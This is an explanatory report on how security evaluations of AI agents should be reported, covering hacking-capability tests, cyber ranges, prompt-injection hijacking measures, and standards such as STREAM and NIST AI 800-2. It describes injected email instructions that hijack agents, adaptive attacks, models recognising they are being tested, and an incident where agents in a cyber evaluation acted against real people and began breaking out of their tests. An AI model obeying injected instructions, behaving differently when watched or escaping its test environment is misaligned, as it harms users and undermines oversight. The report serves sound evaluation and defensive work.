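# Reporting Standards for Security Evaluations of AI Agents

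## What a security evaluation measures and what its report claims

A security evaluation of an AI agent tests either how well the agent can break into computer systems or how well it resists attacks. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Model developers, government institutes and outside testers run these evaluations, and their reports range from blog posts with a few charts to hundred-page documents. The claim a reader remembers from a report, such as "the model can hack a company network" or "the agent resists 99% of attacks", can be much stronger than the test supports.

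### One run, from start to stop

In an invented example of such a test, an evaluator sets up a small web shop on an isolated machine and hides a string of random characters in a file that only the shop's administrator can read. The evaluator instructs the agent to find the string and submit it. The agent scans the machine and finds a login page and an old form for uploading product photos. It tries some common passwords, which fail. It then writes a short program, disguises it as a photo and uploads it. The shop's server runs the program, which reads the file, and the agent submits the string after forty steps.

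That attempt is called a run, which is one agent working on one task from start to stop. The language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into commands, passes them to the machine, feeds the output back to the model and keeps track of the instructions and history. The evaluator also sets a token budget, which is the most text the model may process in one run, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the budget had run out at step thirty, the run would have been scored as a failure. The transcript records what the agent wrote and did and the output it received. A reader can use it to check that the agent got in through the upload form and didn't just find the string in a log file.

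Real evaluations have the same parts on a much larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran each of nine models ten times on each of 71 such tasks. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes the resulting 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. The scaffold offered five tools: Python, a command line, two programs for taking apart compiled software, and one for submitting the hidden string. If a model replied without using a tool, the scaffold added a message urging it to continue. A run ended when the agent submitted the right string, exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens.

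A security evaluation always tests a system together with its operating context. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity, such as its name, version and any extra training, from its operating context, which covers the settings, tools and token limit. In an exercise described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries changed the context by removing the Python tool from two agents' scaffolds. On one set of 79 tasks, token use rose about thirteenfold for one agent and 120-fold for the other, as both found clumsier ways to do the same work. A finding about "the model" that omits the scaffold and the token budget leaves out part of what the evaluator tested.

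### Attacking and being attacked

The web shop is a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise that the agent solves by breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden string. Such tasks mostly test one skill at a time. A real intrusion takes many steps across many machines, so evaluators also build simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

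Zero Energy, one of the harder ranges that followed, simulates a research company with much stronger defences, and its builders did not plant a way in. An agent starts with a network connection but no login for the company's Windows domains, and has to recover the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models are able to do but doesn't establish what a member of the public could get the released product to do.

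Other evaluations measure how well an agent resists attacks against it. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might tell the agent to forward a login code to a stranger. The attack can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as a single input. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency NIST, pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injected task and counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the injected task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports the results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

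People use "security performance" to mean both an agent's ability to carry out attacks and its resistance to them. A high success rate on capture-the-flag tasks means the agent is dangerous if misused, while a high attack success rate means it is easy to turn against its own user. Neither result can substitute for the other, because a model may obey every stray instruction in an inbox whether or not it can hack. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing bodies, also lists adversarial probing for weaknesses and tests of agents' task performance as separate categories, though it covers neither in full.

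Definitions of failure differ even among resistance tests. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, an agent failed if it refused the harmless task it had been given along with the injection. CAISI's hijacking measure has no such rule. An agent that refused to open any email, and so was useless to its owner, would fail Seah and colleagues' exercise but get a perfect score on CAISI's measure.

### Five kinds of claim

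Results like these can support very different statements. In rising order of the evidence they need, with an invented example of each:

1. It happened once. "The agent took over the test company's network in one run."
2. It happens at this rate. "The agent solves three in ten expert-level capture-the-flag tasks on this token budget."
3. It happens more often than in another system. "Hidden instructions on web pages hijack this browser agent more often than its main rival."
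4. It does not happen. "No email can make the agent give away a user's password."
5. The agent is ready for use. "The bank can let the agent read customers' messages and prepare payments."

A single transcript is enough to show that something happened once, provided the success was genuine. AISI's claim about Mythos Preview goes little further than that. AISI concluded from the runs that finished The Last Ones that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended business systems once somebody has gained access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

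An attack success rate needs a stated set of tasks, fixed conditions and a count of every run, including those with unfavorable results. It also needs a stated unit, such as one attempt per task or several. CAISI tested five injected tasks on one agent and found an average attack success rate of 57% when the attacker had a single attempt at each. With 25 attempts at each, the average was 80%. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a real attacker can keep trying. The 57% average also combines tasks that would cause different amounts of harm, such as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program.

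A measured success rate also may not hold outside the test set. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that an agent that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set. Real targets don't come from the set, and the agent may do worse on them or considerably better.

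Two rates can be compared only if the conditions behind them match in every way that matters. In AISI's transcripts, one of the nine models, which AISI left anonymous, refused to take part in at least 30% of its runs, typically by submitting its refusal through the tool meant for the hidden string. A ranking by pass rate would have placed it low on hacking skill, but the refusals were not evidence of whether it had that skill. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether the model could solve the tasks it had never attempted.

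A claim that something does not happen covers every attack of the relevant kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, and no list of attempts, however long, can include them all.

Readiness is harder still to establish, because much of the evidence it needs lies outside the test. That evidence includes how bad a failure would be, what the agent can reach, and who would notice if it went wrong. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what one can infer from test scores, recommends splitting composite claims into their parts and keeping the empirical claim separate from the decision, because a sound measurement isn't enough to settle policy. It also recommends naming who could observe each thing that the claim assumes. If nobody can see whether an agent's mistakes reach clients, a claim about harm to clients isn't ready for testing.

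The order of the five is therefore only approximate at the top. A company might reasonably use an agent that attackers sometimes hijack if the agent has access to nothing worth stealing, and reject one with a very low attack success rate if a rare success would empty a customer's account. CAISI similarly says that theft of user data deserves serious attention because it would do much more damage than other attacks, even though it succeeded less often in CAISI's tests.

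### Why finding nothing proves less than finding something

If an agent takes over a network once, it has the ability to do so, and if one email hijacks it, it is vulnerable to hijacking by email. Later failures don't change either conclusion. A series of failures with no success is much harder to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability or weakness, or the test may not have given either a proper chance to show.

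Barnett and Thiergart describe an evaluation result as a lower bound on a model's capability, without an upper bound. Their main example concerns elicitation, the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a kind of memory bug. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Reading the 5% as the model's limit would have understated its success rate on these bugs by a factor of twenty.

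An agent can also fail a test before it reaches the part that the test is meant to measure. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment. Some models also now behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

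When evaluations measure an agent's resistance to attack, their weakest part is usually the attacks they use. CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best at resisting known injections, and the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI staff wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time.

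Newer models show the same gap. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fixed injections on seven agents across 1,024 tasks, and no agent fell for more than 4% of them. It then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack in response to what the agent did. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. A weak test can therefore misrank agents as well as understate how often attacks succeed. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate under fixed attacks, about a quarter of Sonnet 5's, but its rate under adaptive attacks was more than double Sonnet 5's.

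Weak tests also make defences look better than they are. In one case from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, the standard fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to the model would have appeared to work.

A weak test makes an agent look less dangerous than it is when it measures the agent's ability to attack, and more secure than it is when it measures the agent's ability to resist attack. Both errors are reassuring, so they are easy to leave uncorrected.

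Failures are still useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of human misuse if they were better than real attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, for instance because they had a version without safety training. They think current evaluations fall short of that. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin in decisions. That seems right, but somebody still has to choose the margin, and given the jump from 5% to 71%, it may need to be very wide.

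Sometimes it is better not to base a claim on a result. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist prompt injection, also tried an automatic tool that improves attacks by trial and error. Against most of the systems, the tool had no successes to learn from. The paper states that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks, though it could have presented the result as strong resistance.

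### Who relies on the reports

Developers use evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra protections after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These companies acted because they could not show that the risk was absent, and the same reasoning applies to security. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's hacking ability so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records the sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. That reply has the weakness of any argument from something not happening, because the lack of a catastrophe does not show that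 a model with these capabilities could not cause one.

A firm about to connect an agent to its mailboxes needs to know how easily a stranger's email could steer it. Besides the engineers who do the testing, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Few of them will read transcripts, so much of what they learn will depend on how the summary is worded.

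Governments use these reports to issue warnings and, in some places, to regulate. After the Zero Energy result in December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result a significant step up. According to Help Net Security, he also cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or that a model could evade a capable team of human defenders, which the range did not have.

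## What the published standards ask a report to contain

Haigh's caution is based on one detail, that the test had no human defenders. If the report had left this out, readers would not have known about the limit. Several groups have tried to settle which details a report must include.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models, often called model reports or system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The group saw more agreement about which abilities should cause alarm in this area than in most others. They write that many of the criteria also apply to cybersecurity and that extending the standard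 to it would be "relatively straightforward".

STREAM's requirements seem to suit tests of hacking ability, since details such as the number of tasks and the version of the model matter in the same way whatever the subject. Tests of resistance to attack would need additional requirements. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system misbehave. CAISI's hijacking tests use attacks written for one particular agent, so they are closer to red-teaming than to a benchmark. A version of the standard for such tests would have to require evaluators to report who wrote the attacks and how long the writers kept trying.

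### The six groups of criteria in STREAM

STREAM's criteria on threat relevance require a report to name the ability under test, the kind of attacker it would help and the route to harm. Readers need this information to judge whether the test suits the threat and to notice threats that no test covers. In one of the invented examples that accompany STREAM, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree.

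A report must also state which scores, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert skill. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence of that skill and would call for more testing. The report should also say whether the evaluators chose these ranges before or after they ran the test, because evaluators who choose a threshold afterwards can fit it to the result.

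The same reasoning could work for hacking. An agent that cannot solve beginners' capture-the-flag tasks is unlikely to take over a company network. But this inference assumes that the score reflects the agent's full ability, so a rule-out threshold is only as reliable as the elicitation used to get the score. Before GPT-4 Turbo got a better scaffold, for example, its score on buffer overflows would have fallen well below most thresholds.

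The last requirement on threat relevance is a sample task and its answer, with any dangerous parts redacted. One example can convey a test's difficulty better than a paragraph of description.

Nine criteria deal with how evaluators built and graded the test. The report should say how many tasks there were, how the evaluators picked them if they used only part of a longer test, and what counted as success. For agents, it should also give the number of subtasks or some other indication of size. Six of the nine concern the people or language models that grade answers. These six matter little when success means submitting the right hidden string, but more when somebody has to decide, for instance, whether an agent that began to follow an injected instruction and then stopped was hijacked. If a language model makes that decision, STREAM requires the report to name it, describe its instructions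 and say whether anybody compared its grades with human ones. Earlier research found that such graders can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably.

The criteria on elicitation begin with the exact model version. Developers sometimes test a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that may differ from the one they release. The report must specify which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and which safeguards each one had. If the evaluators tested only an earlier version, the report must include an estimate of how much its abilities differ from those of the released model. Earlier versions are often less capable, so their scores may understate what the released model can do.

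McCaslin and colleagues say evaluators should ideally test models both with and without safeguards, since testing without them shows what an attacker might get after bypassing them. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests when its safeguards were in place, perhaps because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also damages its other abilities. For full credit, a report must also describe the prompts, the scaffold and its tools, and state the limit on tokens or time.

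McCaslin and colleagues expect that most reports should give both the average score and the best one. The average describes typical behaviour, but one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. Each figure needs a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The report should also give the number of runs, which in STREAM means complete passes through the test, not single attempts at a task. In one invented example, the mean over ten passes is 47.3%, with a confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and the best pass scores 68.8%. The number of passes matters most for the best score, because the best of a hundred passes will usually be higher than the best of ten.

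Reports should also give results under changed conditions, or state that none were tested. In the same example, a better scaffold raises the mean to 52.6%, and also using a larger budget and keeping the best of five answers raises it to 63.7%. All three figures describe the same model, so a developer who reported only the lowest would be accurate but would omit most of what a concerned reader wants to know.

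A score also needs something to compare it with. The best comparison is usually with human experts, and the report should then say how many took part, what qualified them, and how much time and help they had. If there is no human comparison, STREAM requires a reason and some other reference point. Comparing with earlier models is easier, but each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last even as successive models become dangerous. AISI's figure for how long a human expert would need on The Last Ones is an estimate, not a record of what experts did, so it would presumably count as an alternative reference point.

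The final group, on interpretation, requires a report to state its conclusion about the model's risk, how much each test contributed, and what evidence could have "falsified" the conclusion. The falsification requirement goes further than a threshold for a single test, because a conclusion usually rests on several tests. In STREAM's example, the developer lists five conditions, such as the model beating the human experts' average on at least two benchmarks, and commits to a higher risk rating if the model meets any three. The developer also sends the list to AISI and CAISI before testing starts. Evaluators may still change their minds afterwards, provided they say so. A report on a hacking evaluation could meet this requirement in one sentence, for example by stating that the developer committed in advance to a higher rating if the agent completed a particular cyber range even once.

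McCaslin and colleagues also want a report to record notable disagreements among the people who interpreted the results. In their example, three of eight safety staff object to the risk rating, and one of them thinks the testers did too little to imitate well-funded attackers. An outside panel backs the majority by two to one, and the company keeps the rating but brings forward the next evaluation. Readers who saw only the rating would not know it was a close call. If nobody disagreed, the report should say so and explain what would have happened if someone had.

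Under the same group of criteria, a report should include a forecast of how the model's performance might improve after release and state how much time staff had to consider the results before release. For some past releases, staff had only hours or days.

STREAM grades only what a report discloses. A developer could satisfy all 28 criteria with a badly designed test, as long as the report gave outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. The information must also be in the report itself. A report loses credit for omitting human performance on a benchmark, even if the benchmark's creators measured it and a reader could look it up.

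### How three model reports compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who also co-wrote STREAM, then checked how much of this information developers were already publishing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before STREAM. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers graded the reporting independently, and all three then settled any differences. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finishing.

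Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 of the 28 apply to any one test. For 16 of those 23, Reed and colleagues found at least one report that gave the minimum information for at least one test, and for eight of the 16 they found one that earned full credit. No report gave even the minimum for the other seven. No report included sample questions, full elicitation details or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions.

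Those totals combine the best of all three reports, and each report did much worse on its own. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. The reports also had different strengths. On a virology test that all three developers used in some form, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores.

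The virology test also shows how an omitted detail can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and the older o1, which suggested no progress. It had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in a harder format in which they had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report appeared, so this was not concealment. But readers could not have known that the easier format might have reached the limit of what it could measure.

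Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, so typical practice was probably worse. They did not examine the reports' cybersecurity sections, and their study of three documents from early 2025 cannot show what developers disclose now.

### The American draft on benchmark evaluations

STREAM comes from researchers who have no power over the companies. The closest official document in the United States is NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices that CAISI released on 30 January 2026. It covers automated benchmark evaluations of both language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. Public comments closed on 31 March. In July, the international network NAAIMES was still citing the initial draft.

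NIST has since opened other drafts for comment, including *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Uplift is the help a person gets from it. Comments on the uplift draft close in February 2027.

The draft of AI 800-2 has three practices on analysis and reporting, which Princeton University researchers discuss in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The practice on statistical analysis separates two sources of random variation. A model may respond differently to the same task when it is repeated, and a different sample of tasks would have produced a different score. According to the draft, prompt wording and conditions in the test environment can also shift results, and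 the statistics may not account for these effects. NIST's *New Report* announces a later publication, AI 800-3, on statistical models for evaluation data.

In its practice on sharing, the draft says evaluators should consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers would go further and make transcripts a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety. They used a language model to check full transcripts from τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, against rules such as charging the correct amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown.

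The third practice is to report "qualified claims", meaning claims that include their conditions and limits. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* supports this and adds that evaluators should not present a single run as proof of a reliable ability, or assume that a more accurate model is more reliable. It also says they should state whether the agent will work alone or under human supervision, since 90% accuracy may be good enough in one case but not the other.

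In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons points out that evaluations increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training.

### Accuracy and reliability

The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on accuracy and treats repeated runs as a way to measure it with more certainty. They argue that the differences between runs are themselves a finding. Their evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task.

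The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* describes a study that used twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it copes when conditions change, which the researchers measured by rewording instructions, rearranging data and introducing faults such as timeouts. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety covers how often it breaks set rules and how much harm follows.

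Agents often coped with real technical faults but failed when a request was reworded. Most could not tell which tasks they would get wrong. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. They also found grading errors in τ-bench. When they removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, so the grading errors caused some of the apparent overconfidence.

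An invented example shows why this matters for security. Two agents each solve seven of ten hacking tasks on average. One solves the same seven every time, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task on every attempt. After a single run of each task, their scores could easily be identical. If each agent then gets three independent attempts per task, the first still solves seven. The second has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of failing a given task all three times, so it should solve about 9.7 tasks on average.

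A company looking for an agent to do routine work would prefer the first agent, because it can learn which jobs not to give it. A company worried about being attacked should fear the second more, because unreliability offers little protection against an attacker who can try again. The Princeton researchers' argument is mostly about agents that people want to use, and it is convincing for those. In tests of attacking ability, a low consistency score shouldn't reassure anyone. Both kinds of evaluation need results for each task across several runs, which an average does not provide.

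### Guidance from the international network and Canada

NAAIMES wrote its 2026 document for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they didn't build. The document builds on the NIST draft. It expressly leaves out agent evaluations, red-teaming and the interpretation of results, which are the three subjects on which people writing security reports most need help. NAAIMES says its practices still apply to many agent evaluations, and it refers readers to other sources for the rest, including the NIST draft.

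Some practices that NAAIMES recommends carry over well, including splitting the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators explore freely on two to five tasks, adjust prompts and settings on roughly 70–80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Evaluators who improve a scaffold on the same tasks used for the published score tend to overstate what the agent can do, and the network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

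NAAIMES also asks evaluators to keep full logs, along with the model version, the company that served the model, the version of the test code and all the settings. Evaluators should label each log as debugging, development or final test, so that an auditor can later check that nobody reclassified a disappointing final run as a practice run. NAAIMES does not ask evaluators to publish the logs.

The network also recommends preregistration, by which it means writing and approving the planned experiments and a draft report before preparing the model for testing. If a model remarks during a test that it seems to be in one, evaluators should record this in the report, though a model that makes no such remark may still have noticed.

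Canada's contribution to a series of posts by the network's members is broader and covers what to withhold as well as what to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and science (ISED), proposes that every report state at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, including statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. STREAM's 28 criteria do not include conflicts of interest, perhaps because readers already know that a developer's model report comes from the developer. Disclosing them matters more when an outside firm publishes the results and the developer is its client.

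ISED recommends reporting confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

ISED favors openness by default, but publishing every detail of a successful attack would show readers how to repeat it. ISED therefore distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, who may need the full details to fix a weakness. The public should still get a general description of the data and the set-up, but not the complete test set, which could end up in the training data of later models.

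The public must then take somebody's word for the withheld part. McCaslin and colleagues partly address this by letting a developer omit sensitive details without losing credit if an independent party has seen them and the report includes that party's statement. ISED's post has no equivalent. Such a statement seems worth requiring for security evaluations, where the withheld part may be the attack that determines the conclusion.

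None of these documents is binding. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to law, because developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The score should reflect the model rather than a flaw in the test, it should hold outside the test, and other people should be able to get the same score if they repeat the test. But McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test that used a private model version, scaffold or set of tasks.

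### Coverage of four reporting problems

The table compares the three published documents on four problems that come up in almost every security evaluation of an agent. It leaves out the NIST draft, whose reporting practices include the statistical advice described above. The three documents agree most closely on uncertainty. For unfinished runs, an evaluator could follow all three and still not report whether a run that reached its token budget counted as a failure, or how many runs crashed and were dropped from the total. The documents leave a similar gap for judgements that evaluators publish while testing continues.

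| Problem | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | NAAIMES | ISED | Not covered by any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished runs | Disclose limits on tokens or time | Record faults and decide whether to rerun the affected part | Nothing specific | How to count runs that hit a limit, crash or are stopped |
| Private test sets | Give a sample task, redacted if necessary; an independent party can vouch for withheld details | Keep questions or answers private to reduce contamination | Withhold a large share; compare scores on the public and withheld parts | How far a score on hidden tasks supports a claim about real targets |
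| Uncertainty | Confidence interval or similar measure, with the number of passes through the test | Standard errors or intervals; several attempts per task | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | How to treat uncertainty caused by unfinished runs |
| Early judgements | Say whether thresholds came before the results, and how long staff had to consider them | Approve the experiments and a draft report in advance | Nothing specific | What evaluators may conclude while tests are still running |

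## What unfinished runs can show

When a run ends without success, the agent may have given up or reached a limit, a technical fault may have cut the run short, or the evaluator may have stopped it. A report that calls all four "failures" is hard to interpret, because each ending supports a different conclusion about what the agent can do.

### Four endings short of success

An agent that gives up ends the run itself, so a larger budget would not have changed that run, but different instructions might have. In the international exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, both agents had a tool for giving up. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs under the standard prompt, but in 30–33% under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Model E rarely gave up under any prompt.

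An agent may also stop because it wrongly believes it has finished. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave agents files with millions of items to process. One agent opened its file with a tool that displayed only the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more. The agent ignored the warning, submitted 49 answers and declared the task complete with about 99% of its token budget left. This is a failure of the agent as tested, but it doesn't show that the model was unable to do the job.

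Refusals are a special case among unfinished runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models three times on each of the 39 tasks in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 times before using any tool, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 times. The researchers scored the refusals as failures but listed them in a separate column. They attribute Fable's 0% success rate to its policy filter and do not treat it as evidence that the model cannot hack.

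If an agent reaches a limit, the evaluator learns only that it had not succeeded by that point. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known. The run counts as a failure when the claim is "the agent solves this task within 10 million tokens", but it does not settle the claim "the agent cannot solve this task".

A run that ends in a technical fault gives no information about what the agent would have done next. If the fault had nothing to do with the agent, as with a power cut, the evaluator can repeat the run without biasing the result. But if the agent helped to cause the fault, dropping the run can bias the result. For example, if an agent scans a target so aggressively that the target crashes, dropping every such run would remove one style of attack from the results.

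Faults can also occur in runs that end for other reasons. Seah and colleagues searched transcripts from InterCode, another set of capture-the-flag tasks, for phrases such as "Service unavailable". They found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task said to use a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was actually named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. The affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the failures aren't meaningless, but the success rates may be too low.

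When an evaluator stops a run, the meaning of the stop depends on the reason for it. A rule set in advance and applied to every run works much like a limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used such a rule to save money in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. A second language model read the answers an agent submitted and ended the run after three in a row that meant the same thing. On a set of hard mathematics problems, 94% of the runs in which agents got no feedback ended this way, and only 6% used up their tokens. A reader who saw only the 6% figure might wrongly conclude that the other agents had finished or given up. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the second model may be stricter on some subjects than on others.

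Runs stopped on somebody's judgement are harder to interpret because they probably differ from the rest. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It added real-time monitoring before resuming them, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). Such monitoring makes staff more likely to halt a run partway. If they halt a run because the agent has started to break out of its test, that agent may be one of the most capable, and recording the run as a failed attack would make it look much less capable than it is.

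The log doesn't always show why a run ended. In one of Seah and colleagues' transcripts, an agent wrote at turn 71, and again at turn 72, that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. If it had continued until its tokens ran out, the log would have listed the run as reaching its limit, even though the agent had already said it was giving up and a fault may have been the cause.

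In tests of resistance to attack, unfinished runs bias the result in the opposite direction. If a run ends before the agent encounters the attack, counting it as a resisted attack makes the agent look safer than it is. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests in which one email contains a hidden instruction. In 20 tests, the agent crashes or reaches its limit before opening that email, and in eight of the others, the instruction hijacks the agent. The attack success rate is 8% across all the runs but 10% across the 80 in which the agent opened the email.

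### How much a larger budget helps

Evaluators limit the tokens, turns (one turn is one reply from the model, usually with a command), time or money an agent can use. Limits keep tests affordable, and until recently they seemed to make results only slightly less accurate, because agents that hadn't succeeded early usually got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released in November 2025. Inference scaling means getting better results by letting a model process more text while it works.

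AISI did the study with Irregular, another organisation that tests models' hacking ability. Each ran part of its own private task set on models released before and during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, which was 10 to 50 times the usual budget in the field. The scaffolds condensed the agents' earlier work so that the agents could continue after filling the context window.

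Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved at 50 million. This does not mean that the average success rate rose by eight percentage points, because a task that an agent solves only once, late in one of several attempts, counts fully toward the 8% but adds very little to the average.

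Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore yields about the same gain as going from 5 to 10 million, at five times the cost. Single runs were still cheap for a security team, costing about $10 on average at AISI's limit and always less than $60. The total becomes large because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each.

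AISI cautions that the study covered only hacking tasks, and that results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, suggest some software engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way. AISI also says it could not precisely separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds', and that the samples were large enough to show the effect of budget but too small for precise success rates, so the curves could shift with more runs.

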